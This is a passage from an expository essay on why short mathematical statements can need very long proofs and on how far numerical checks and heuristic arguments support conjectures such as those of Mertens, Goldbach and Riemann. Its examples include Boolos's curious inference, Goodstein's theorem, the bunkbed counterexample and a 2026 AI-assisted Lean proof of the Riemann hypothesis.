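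Formal proof has strengthened Teller's reply. The remaining computer work in Gonthier's proof consists of inferences that a kernel has checked, and a person can read the kernel, though nobody could read all the inferences. Accepting the proof still requires trusting a physical machine, so it does not meet Tymoczko's standard. But that standard is not a good guide to reliability, since Kempe's proof was wrong even though it was short enough for any mathematician to survey.

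Tymoczko's objection is stronger as a complaint about understanding. A reader who follows Viazovska's proof learns why no packing can be denser than E8, while much of the proof for dimension 3 is a long list of arrangements that fail. CMS Notes' *Just Not Obvious* (2024) observes that the four colour theorem seems obvious to many people after half an hour of doodling, but that it still had no proof a human could comprehend. The mathematician John Conway expected someone to eventually find a proof of the Kepler conjecture without a computer, though American Scientist added that it might take another 400 years.

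## Why a short statement can need a long proof

Hardly anyone doubted the Kepler conjecture or the four colour theorem, but the known proofs of both are very long. The length of a proof doesn't depend on how surprising its conclusion is, though it is reasonable to ask for more evidence when a claim is surprising.

### Improbable claims and hard proofs

Several writers have argued that the more improbable a claim is to begin with, the more evidence it needs. A neighbour's word is enough to show that there is a dog in the street, for example, but not a tiger. David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous. Pierre-Simon Laplace later wrote that we should examine a claim more carefully the harder it is to accept, and around 1980 the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary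 evidence.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the axioms, the definitions and the methods people know. If a rope fits tightly round the equator and is then lengthened by one metre, it can be lifted about 16 centimetres off the ground all the way round. Most people expect the gap to be too small to notice. The proof takes one line. The radius of a circle is its circumference divided by 2π, so an extra metre of rope adds 1/(2π) metres to the radius, whatever the size of the earth. Kepler's claim is very hard to prove, even though it is much less surprising. The same claim can also be easy to prove by one method and hard by another, as the theorem about the sides of a triangle is with Euclid's methods and with coordinates.

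The maxim does apply to a report that someone has found a proof. By Bayes's rule, a reader who thinks the conclusion is probably false has good reason to look harder for a mistake. But a correct proof does not need extra steps just because the theorem is surprising.

### No computable limit on proof length

No computable function of a provable statement's length limits how long its shortest proof can be. For any computable function b, however fast it grows, there is a provable statement whose shortest proof has more than b(n) symbols, where n is the number of symbols in the statement.

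If a computable function b(n) gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement of n symbols, a computer could decide whether a statement is provable. It would calculate b(n), list every string of up to b(n) symbols, and check whether any of them is a formal proof of the statement. The list is finite, so the search would end, and if it found no proof, the statement would be unprovable. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide which statements of arithmetic are provable, so no such function exists.

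In modern terms, Turing assumed that a program H could tell whether any program will eventually stop on a given input. We could then use H to write another program, D, which reads the text of a program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D runs forever; otherwise, D stops. When D reads its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, so H cannot exist.

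Arithmetic can describe how programs run. If a program stops, the record of its run can be turned into a proof that it stops. If it never stops, there is no such proof, provided the axioms are true. A procedure that decided which statements are provable could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, and no procedure can do that.

For any computable limit on proof length that depends on the length of the statement, some provable statement has no proof within the limit. This is true even if the limit for a statement of n symbols is a tower of n tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) proves a similar result for statements of pure logic, which need no mathematical axioms.

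For each n, there is still a limit on how long the shortest proof of a provable statement of n symbols can be, because there are only finitely many such statements. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) describes a limit using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. A program can search for a proof of a statement and stop when it finds one. If it runs longer than the maximum for its length, it will never stop, so the statement has no proof.

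Gregory Chaitin had used the same idea for counterexamples. Suppose a computer can check a claim one whole number at a time. If the claim is false, its smallest counterexample lies below a limit that depends on the claim's length. In principle, checking every number up to that limit and finding no counterexample would prove the claim. But no program can compute the Busy Beaver function, so nobody has a general way to know how many numbers to check.

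A computer can always determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string up to that length. This can take too long to be practical, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives 20ⁿ strings of length n. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel suggested that a machine might need only about n or n² steps, in which case it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, notes that this would imply P = NP (roughly, that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check). Based on experience rather than proof, he doubts that such a machine is possible, because mathematics seems hard even for people and computers working together, and part of that difficulty is finding proofs of moderate length.

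### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

Gödel's methods also produce specific statements with very long proofs. Peano arithmetic is the standard first-order theory of whole numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. Let G be the statement "No proof of G in Peano arithmetic has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

Let G be the statement that G itself has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If G had a proof that short, G would be false, and Peano arithmetic could confirm this by checking the proof, so it would prove both G and its negation. This cannot happen if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so G has no proof that short and is therefore true. Peano arithmetic can prove G by going through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and showing that none is a proof of G, but even the shortest proof of G has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms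 in the observable universe.

The argument that G is true took only a few lines because it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. If consistency is added as an axiom, G has a short formal proof. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes computer-checked proofs that a statement of this kind is provable and that all its proofs are long.

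A statement can need a long proof without referring to itself. One example is the claim that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has n symbols or fewer. If we write n in binary, doubling n adds only one digit to the claim. But Buss reports that Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the claim's shortest proof in Peano arithmetic grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. In a theory that proves Peano arithmetic consistent, we can prove the claim by substituting n into the general result. The length of this proof grows only with the number of digits in n (*Incompleteness in the finite domain*, 2016).

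In 1936, Gödel had announced a general result of this kind, now called the speed-up theorem. In first-order arithmetic, the variables stand for numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that for any computable function g, infinitely many theorems at each level have a proof of some length l at the next level up, while their shortest proof at their own level is longer than g(l). *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes him as writing that moving up a level shortens "by an extraordinary amount, infinitely many of the proofs already available".

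Gödel measured a proof's length by its number of steps, and he never published a proof of his theorem on proof lengths. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved versions that measure length in symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) contains the first publicly known proof of the version that measures length in steps, for the usual language of arithmetic.

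The version that counts symbols follows from undecidability. Let T be a theory that contains arithmetic, and let A be a statement that T cannot prove, such as the statement that T is consistent. Adding A to T as an axiom gives a theory that can prove "A or B" almost immediately for any statement B. T itself can prove "A or B" only if B follows from T together with the negation of A.

Suppose a computable function limited how much longer T's proofs could be than proofs that also assume A. For any B, we could then search T's proofs of "A or B" up to that limit and find out whether B follows from T and the negation of A. But J. Barkley Rosser showed that no procedure can decide what follows from a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic. So no computable function limits the speed-up. This result applies to Gödel's case because each level of arithmetic can prove that the level below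 is consistent.

A richer theory does not always allow much shorter proofs. For example, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes theories that add sets to a weak version of arithmetic without significantly shortening its proofs.

### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an example with a very long first-order proof and a second-order proof of about a page. It has five premises, where s means "the successor of", f is a function and D is a property:

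1. f(n, 1) = s1
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
4. 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does sx.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D, where 5 is short for ssss1. If the objects are the positive whole numbers, the first three premises give these values of f:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| n = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
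| n = 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| n = 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | A tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of twos is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A tower of four twos equals 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. The number f(5, 5) is far larger than anything in the table.

The obvious first-order proof shows that 1 has property D, then 2, then 3, and so on up to f(5, 5). Intermediate lemmas can often shorten a proof, but they do not shorten this one enough. Ketland (2025) explains in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* that Boolos studied a standard textbook's first-order system, which allows such lemmas, and showed that every derivation of the conclusion in it has at least f(4, 4) symbols. For systems that do not allow lemmas, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* that a proof takes around f(5, 5) steps.

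The second-order proof avoids calculating f(5, 5). Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. N is inductive, and every inductive set contains all of N.

Call n good if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. First, 1 is good. By premise 1, f(1, 1) is s1, which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, then so is f(1, sx), because by premise 2 it is the result of applying s twice to f(1, x). The values of x for which f(1, x) is in N therefore form an inductive set, so they include all of N.

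Next, if n is good, so is sn. By premise 1, f(sn, 1) is in N. By premise 3, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)), so if f(sn, x) is in N, f(sn, sx) is too, because n is good. So f(sn, x) is in N for every x in N.

The good objects therefore form an inductive set, so it contains all of N. Since 5 is in N, it is good, and f(5, 5) is in N. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with property D also form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D.

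The proof is short because second-order logic lets us talk about "every inductive set". Boolos's premises are not about sets, and first-order logic has no variables for them. But the same argument would work in a first-order theory with axioms about sets, such as ordinary set theory.

Benzmüller and colleagues found that no automated prover they tried could solve the problem unaided. Once they supplied one or two definitions like those of "inductive" and N, several provers found the necessary lemmas and completed the proof. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) reports that finding the lemmas and completing the proof takes milliseconds after a person supplies a single definition. In this case, most of the difficulty was choosing what to define.

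Boolos concluded that standard first-order systems cannot be a good model of how people recognise that a conclusion follows, since people see that this conclusion follows without going through the long derivation. Defenders of the Standard View can choose second-order logic or set theory as their formal system, so this is not a strong objection to their view. But the example does show that a formal proof may exist in some system and be unrelated to why people accept the conclusion.

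Ketland (2005) gives more ordinary examples. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Saying directly in first-order logic that there are at least 100 people, without using numbers or sets, takes 100 variables and 4,950 clauses, each stating that two of the variables stand for different people. It is shorter to say that for any 99 things there is a person different from each of them, which takes only 99 such clauses. Even so, Ketland thinks the shortest derivation of the conclusion would probably have more than 100 million symbols, while a proof that uses numbers and sets takes a few lines. His figure is an estimate, unlike Boolos's proven minimum. Buss had shown in 1987 that the length of such proofs need not grow faster than a fixed power of the number of people.

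### Goodstein's theorem

Some true statements about whole numbers have no proof at all in Peano arithmetic. Reuben Goodstein published a theorem in 1944 that later turned out to be one of them. To form one of his sequences, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result with powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and continue with larger bases. If we start with 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we start with 4, it grows:

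| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Goodstein's theorem states that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. This is hard to believe from the first few terms, and for the sequence that starts with 4, the number of steps needed has over 121 million digits.

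The proof uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Later ordinals include ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The last column of the table shows the ordinal obtained by replacing the base with ω at each stage. Changing the base leaves this ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals fall even while the numbers rise.

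A sequence of ordinals cannot keep falling forever. For example, take ordinals of the form ω·a + b, where a and b are finite. While a stays the same, b can fall only finitely many times. When a falls, b may jump to a much larger number, but a can also fall only finitely many times. Similar reasoning covers the larger ordinals in Goodstein's proof, which all lie below an ordinal called ε₀. The sequence must therefore end, and it can end only at 0.

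Rathjen explains in *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (2014) that Goodstein took the idea from Gentzen's proof that arithmetic is consistent. Gentzen needed the principle that certain falling sequences of ordinals below ε₀ always end, and Goodstein found number sequences that closely match them. In his original version, the base can rise by any amount at each step. If Peano arithmetic could prove that version, it could carry out Gentzen's argument and prove its own consistency, which Gödel had shown is impossible. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that even the version in which the base rises by 1 has no proof in Peano arithmetic.

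Peano arithmetic can still prove that the sequence from any particular starting number reaches 0, but it cannot prove the general statement. Similarly, the two axioms of addition alone prove every particular case of a + b = b + a but not the general law. Adding the principle of induction up to ε₀ to Peano arithmetic is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. The mathematician James Henle therefore goes too far when he describes the theorem, in a passage quoted in *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021), as provable only with "the extra powers of set theory".

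### Long first proofs

These results show that some short statements need very long proofs, but they do not show that any famous theorem is one of them. A known proof, however long, only puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. To show that the Kepler conjecture or the four colour theorem needs a long proof, someone would have to choose a formal system and rule out every short proof in it, as Boolos did for his inference.

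The first proof of a theorem can be much longer than necessary. A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The next day, the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge suggested that much of the code might be unnecessary.

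On 25 November, within five days of the original proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions that also prove a more general form of the hypothesis. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for a version meant to be readable and about 76,000 for a compact one, excluding comments and blank lines. The compact version is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original, which had 17 million lines, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same things. The length of the original was therefore a poor measure of how hard the theorem is.

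## How far examples and heuristic arguments support a conclusion

Most mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades before its proof in November 2026, and Understanding AI reports that the conclusion did not surprise them. Computers had already checked trillions of cases. But other claims about numbers have passed a great many checks and still turned out to be false, so the number of checks alone cannot explain why the belief was reasonable.

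### Three patterns that failed

In 1919 George Pólya asked whether at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit of 2 or more have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, and 1 has none. Up to 20, twelve numbers have an odd count and eight have an even count. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the pattern fails somewhere, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the first failure, at 906,150,257. Numbers with an even count outnumber the rest for most limits between there and 906,488,079, but never by more than 829.

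A similar belief concerned the number of primes up to x. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up this density as far as x gives the logarithmic integral, li(x). It estimates the number of primes very well, but it always seemed to be slightly too large:

| x | Primes up to x | Excess of li(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 |
| 10⁸ | 5,761,455 | 754 |
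| 10¹⁰ | 455,052,511 | 3,104 |
| 10¹⁶ | 279,238,341,033,925 | 3,214,632 |

In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the number of primes up to x switches between exceeding li(x) and falling below it infinitely often. His proof did not show where the number of primes first exceeds li(x). In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this happens before 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10³⁴. Later calculations found that the number of primes exceeds li(x) near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, but it never does so below 10¹⁹.

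The Mertens function, M(x), is the count of numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number, leaving out any number divisible by the square of a prime. Franz Mertens calculated it by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured in 1897 that it always lies between −√x and √x. Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, recounts that von Sterneck extended the tables and proposed half that bound for every x above 200. Von Sterneck's stronger claim fails near x = 7.76 × 10⁹.

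Mertens conjectured that M(x)/√x always stays between −1 and 1. This holds for every x up to 10¹⁶, a range that Hurst's program can now cover in about a week. The program also found that M(10²⁵) is −258,560,632,948, about 8% of the size the conjecture allows. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele had disproved the conjecture in 1985. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, showed that M(x)/√x goes below −1.837 and above 1.826. Nobody knows a specific counterexample, but Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, proved that the smallest one is below e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits.

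### Why the checks were misleading

All three patterns depend on the Riemann zeta function. For a number s above 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard method extends the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½. A zero's height is its imaginary part.

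If the hypothesis is true, each of the three quantities, suitably scaled, is roughly a constant plus a sum of waves, one for each zero of positive height. In Pólya's problem, the constant corresponds to having about 0.68√x fewer numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors than with an odd number. Near x = 906 million, this deficit is about 20,600, and the pattern can fail only if the waves cancel it.

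For the primes, the constant is −1, because li(x) approximates the number of primes up to x plus half the number of squares of primes up to x, plus smaller terms. The largest wave only reaches 0.14, so a great many waves have to peak at nearly the same x before the number of primes can exceed li(x). In Mertens's problem, the constant is 0, but the largest wave reaches about 0.18 and the total has to reach 1.

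The sizes of the waves add up to infinity, so enough of them peaking together could overcome any constant. Littlewood showed that this does happen for the primes, and that the combined peaks grow at least as fast as some multiple of log log log x. That function grows extremely slowly, from 1.28 when x is 10¹⁶ to only 2.05 when x is 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A table up to 10¹⁶ therefore contains almost no information about what the waves eventually do.

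Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture by looking for a place where many waves peak together. Kim and Nguyen explain that each wave has the form cos(γy − ψ), where y is ln x, γ is the height of a zero and ψ is a fixed shift. The waves peak together at a y where γy − ψ is close to a multiple of 2π for many zeros at once. Odlyzko and te Riele turned the search for such a y into a problem of finding short vectors in a lattice, for which a fast algorithm had appeared in 1982. Kim and Nguyen used newer lattice methods and found their best value in half a day on one processor core.

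Even good data can lead to a poor estimate of where such a pattern fails. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune suggested from experiments that the peaks of M(x)/√x grow like ½√(log log log x). This formula gives 0.57 at 10¹⁶ and reaches 1 only near e^(5.15 × 10²³). Kim and Nguyen's limit has an exponent about 26,000 times smaller, which they think makes the suggestion less credible. *The distribution of the summatory function of the Möbius function* instead gives a probabilistic argument for growth like (log log log x)^(5/4), and *Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024) lists a rival conjecture with √(log log x). Longer tables would hardly help decide between these growth rates, because log log log x rises only from 1.28 to 1.40 between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁵.

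In 1942 A. E. Ingham proved that Pólya's pattern and the Mertens conjecture could each be true only if the heights of the zeros satisfied infinitely many exact equations with whole-number coefficients. Nobody knew of any such equation or had a reason to expect one. Specialists therefore had serious doubts about the Mertens conjecture four decades before its disproof, even though every calculation agreed with it.

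### The bunkbed conjecture

The bunkbed conjecture, which Pieter Kasteleyn proposed in 1985, seems geometrically obvious. It concerns a network of points joined by lines, with an identical copy above it, like the upper bunk of a bed. Vertical posts join some of the points to their copies. A separate coin toss decides whether to remove each line in both bunks, but all the posts stay. According to the conjecture, a point u in the lower bunk is at least as likely to remain connected to another lower point v as to the copy of v in the upper bunk.

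The copy seems further away, since any route to it has to use a post. Mathematicians proved the conjecture for several families of networks, including those in which every pair of points is joined. But *The bunkbed conjecture is false* (Gladkov, Pak and Zimin, 2024) gives a counterexample with 7,222 points and 14,442 lines in each bunk.

Gladkov and colleagues started from an example by Lawrence Hollom that uses six triangular plates, each connecting three points, instead of lines. Each plate has a lower and an upper copy, and a coin flip decides which one survives. The starting point u connects to the lower target v with probability 12/64 and to the upper copy of v with probability 13/64. Gladkov and colleagues replaced each plate with a network of 1,205 points whose three chosen corners behave in nearly the same way. They then matched most outcomes in which u connects to v with equally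 likely outcomes in which u connects to the upper copy. These cancel, and nearly all the remaining outcomes behave like Hollom's example, so u is still more likely to connect to the upper copy than to v.

The difference between the two probabilities is less than 10⁻⁴³³¹. A computer-assisted calculation reduced the counterexample to 82 points, but the difference is still only about 10⁻⁴⁷. Detecting it would take roughly 10⁹⁴ random trials.

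Before finding the counterexample, the same group had checked every connected network with at most eight points. They then used a neural network to propose networks of 20 or 30 points and estimated the probabilities for each from 4,000 random trials. The difference between the two probabilities shrank to below 0.01, about the size of the random error, but the probability for the lower target was always higher. Gladkov and colleagues write that they saw no evidence that an experimental approach could ever succeed. After disproving the conjecture, they concluded that their search had been "doomed to failure".

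They also imagine a "dystopian reality" in which the search had found a network of 100 lines with a detectable difference in the wrong direction. Going through all 2¹⁰⁰ cases (about 10³⁰) to calculate the probabilities exactly would not be feasible. More random trials could make the result as close to certain as anyone wanted, but could never formally disprove the conjecture. They find it uncomfortable to ask whether mathematicians are ready to accept claims known only with high probability, and whether funders would pay to keep raising the probability.

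Such evidence would still have been much better than the tables for the Mertens conjecture. The trials would test one finite fact about one network, with an error that anyone could calculate, whereas the tables gave no information about numbers beyond their end. But as with the random primality test described earlier, other experts would have to repeat the trials or trust that they were random.

A long failure to find a counterexample may mainly reflect how people search. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI also refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical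 Idea*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says this result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", which are hard for people to check alone.

### Counting Goldbach pairs

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Proof Engine's *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2* (2026), an automatically generated review, found no accepted proof as of March 2026.

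Besides the checks, a heuristic estimate of how many pairs of primes add up to a given number gives a reason to believe the conjecture. For 1,000,000, the possible pairs are n and 1,000,000 − n, with n up to 500,000. Since ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8, a number near 1,000,000 has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime. If this chance applies independently to both numbers in a pair, the chance that both are prime is about 1 in 191, so there should be about 2,620 pairs of primes. Smaller numbers are more often prime, so using 1/ln n for each number separately raises the estimate to about 3,080.

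The true count is 5,402. The estimate is too low because the two numbers are not independent. If n is odd, then 1,000,000 − n is odd too, so both are odd half the time rather than a quarter. For neither number to be divisible by 3, n must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, because remainder 0 makes n divisible by 3 and remainder 1 makes 1,000,000 − n divisible by 3. But 5 divides 1,000,000, so if n is not divisible by 5, the other number isn't either.

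| Prime | Chance that both numbers avoid it, if independent | Actual chance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 4/5 | × 5/4 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 |

Continuing through all the primes gives a total correction factor of about 1.76, which raises the estimate for 1,000,000 from 3,080 to about 5,420. This is within half a per cent of the true count. G. H. Hardy and Littlewood published the general formula in 1923.

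The expected number of pairs of primes grows with the even number, and is more than 10¹⁵ for an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸. If the candidate pairs were independent of one another, the probability that none of them consisted of two primes would be less than one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁴. The chance of an exception anywhere beyond that point would also be negligible.

The argument does not prove the conjecture, because the independence it assumes might fail in some way nobody has noticed. For 1,000,001, the first calculation also predicts about 2,600 pairs, but there are none. Two odd numbers cannot add up to an odd number, so one of the primes would have to be 2, and the other would be 999,999, which is divisible by 3.

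### Where the random model of the primes fails

In the 1930s Harald Cramér turned this style of reasoning into a model that independently labels each number n above 2 "prime" with probability 1/ln n. Mathematicians then ask what would almost certainly be true of the resulting set. Up to any large x, it contains about as many numbers as there are primes, but it also contains infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers, whereas 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime.

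This fault is easy to repair by excluding even numbers, and it seemed unlikely to matter for questions about the number of primes in a stretch of numbers. For example, the model predicts that a stretch of length (ln x)³ starting at a large x contains very close to (ln x)² primes. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved this prediction false for the actual primes. Infinitely many such stretches contain too many primes by at least some fixed percentage, and infinitely many contain too few. The same holds for any other power above 1 in place of the cube.

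The reason is divisibility by small primes. Of the ten numbers after any multiple of 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, only the first can be prime, because the other nine are each divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. After 210, for instance, 211 is prime but 212 to 220 are not. By comparison, a stretch of ten numbers contains on average 2.3 that are not divisible by any of these four primes.

Maier replaced 210 with the product of many more primes and arranged the stretches after its multiples as the rows of a table. All the numbers in a column leave the same remainder when divided by the product, so small primes either rule out the whole column or leave all of it available. Large primes are spread about equally over the available columns. Maier chose row lengths that gave slightly more available columns than average, so the rows averaged too many primes and at least one row had to have too many. With other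 lengths, he found rows with too few.

Andrew Granville later proposed excluding multiples of small primes before tossing the coins. Cramér had conjectured that the largest gaps between primes near x are about (ln x)² long, but Granville's version suggests they reach at least 1.12 times that length. The original model remains useful for overall counts, but its failure on short stretches shows that a prediction can have probability 1 in a model and still be false for the primes.

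### The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis before 2026

The largest body of numerical evidence for the Riemann hypothesis came from checking zeros. The real-valued function Z(t) is zero exactly when ζ(½ + it) is zero, where i is the square root of −1, so each sign change of Z(t) marks a zero with real part ½. A separate formula counts all the zeros up to a given height. If the number of sign changes matches that count, every zero up to that height has real part ½. David Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that the counts agree up to height 3 × 10¹², which covers about 12 trillion zeros.

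Mathematicians have also proved partial results toward the Riemann hypothesis. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and by 2020 others had proved that more than five-twelfths of them do. These results do not rule out a nontrivial zero off the line.

Proofs of similar statements gave the Riemann hypothesis a different kind of support. One concerns equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 when only remainders after division by a prime p matter. The number of solutions, including one extra "point at infinity", differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. For p = 5, there are 9 solutions, and the bound allows 2 to 10. Helmut Hasse proved this bound in the 1930s, and it is equivalent to a Riemann hypothesis for the equation's zeta function. André Weil extended it to all curves of this kind, and Pierre Deligne proved a far more general version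 in 1974. But the zeros of these zeta functions repeat in a simple pattern, so only finitely many have to be located, and nobody had managed to extend the proofs to Riemann's own function.

Another heuristic argument for the Riemann hypothesis uses the Mertens function, M(x). As Hurst explains, the hypothesis is equivalent to M(x) growing no faster than x raised to any power above ½. If a fair coin decided whether each number counted as plus or minus one, M(x) would almost certainly satisfy this. The same coin model puts M(x) outside Mertens's bounds about a fifth of the time, but the actual M(x) stays within them for every x up to 10¹⁶. The Mertens conjecture is false, as the model predicts, but M(x) is much steadier than a series of coin tosses.

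In 1973 Hugh Montgomery found evidence that the spacings between zeros of the Riemann zeta function follow a particular formula. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognised the formula from the study of large random matrices, and Odlyzko's later calculations matched it closely. This encouraged the idea that the zeros' heights are the eigenvalues of an operator whose eigenvalues must be real. Finding such an operator would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has found one.

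Some mathematicians still doubted the hypothesis. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false and that there was no evidence for it. Aleksandar Ivić set out reasons for doubt in 2003. One was that important features of the zeta function vary on the scale of log log T, where T is the height. This is only about 3.4 at T = 3 × 10¹², so 12 trillion zeros might be unrepresentative, as the tables for the Mertens conjecture had been.

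The hypothesis also came close to failing near height 7,005, where two zeros are so close together that Z(t) only just crosses zero between them. If Z(t) had turned back just before reaching zero, those two zeros would not have been on the line. In 2018 Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao proved that an arbitrarily small change to the function in a certain direction moves some zeros off the line, so the hypothesis, if true, is only barely true. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but some zeros off the line, so a proof of the hypothesis could not rely on symmetry alone. Their function lacks the zeta function's formula as a product over the primes.

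The Riemann hypothesis and the Mertens conjecture had both passed many checks, but the case for the Riemann hypothesis was much stronger. Mathematicians expected from known theory that the Mertens conjecture would eventually fail. They had no similar reason to expect a zero off the critical line, and the proved analogues of the Riemann hypothesis were evidence against one.

### Reasons for belief without proof

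Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) is the standard account of this kind of reasoning. In the basic pattern, a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true, especially if that consequence would have been unlikely if the conjecture were false.

In probability theory, passing a test supports a conjecture more if the conjecture would have been unlikely to pass had it been false. Suppose someone gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true, and it passes a test that it would certainly pass if true. If it would have had a 20% chance of passing if false, its probability rises to about 83%. If that chance was 98%, its probability rises to only about 50.5%. Pólya thought such calculations could show the direction in which belief should move, but he did not think people could usually put meaningful numbers on the strength of that belief.

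This is why one more successful check of Goldbach's conjecture adds so little support. Even if the conjecture failed for some enormous even number, the next one checked would almost certainly be the sum of two primes. The agreement between 5,420 and 5,402 is better evidence, because a formula based on a wrong account of how primes combine would probably have been off by much more.

Alan Baker argued in a 2007 paper, *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?*, that mathematicians should not give much weight to examples merely as examples, however many accumulate, and that in general they don't. A scientist who wants to know about all swans can at least try to sample them fairly, but every number anyone has tested is small. Even 4 × 10¹⁸ is small in this sense, because only finitely many whole numbers lie below it and infinitely many lie above it. The three failed patterns show that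 size also affects how numbers behave.

A tested range is not a fair sample, but sometimes this makes the evidence stronger. The expected number of ways to write an even number as the sum of two primes grows with the number, so an exception to Goldbach's conjecture should be most likely among the small even numbers, which people have already checked. Theory predicted the opposite for the Mertens conjecture, which was most likely to hold for small numbers. A heuristic argument can therefore show how strongly a set of examples supports a conjecture, but only if the argument is roughly right.

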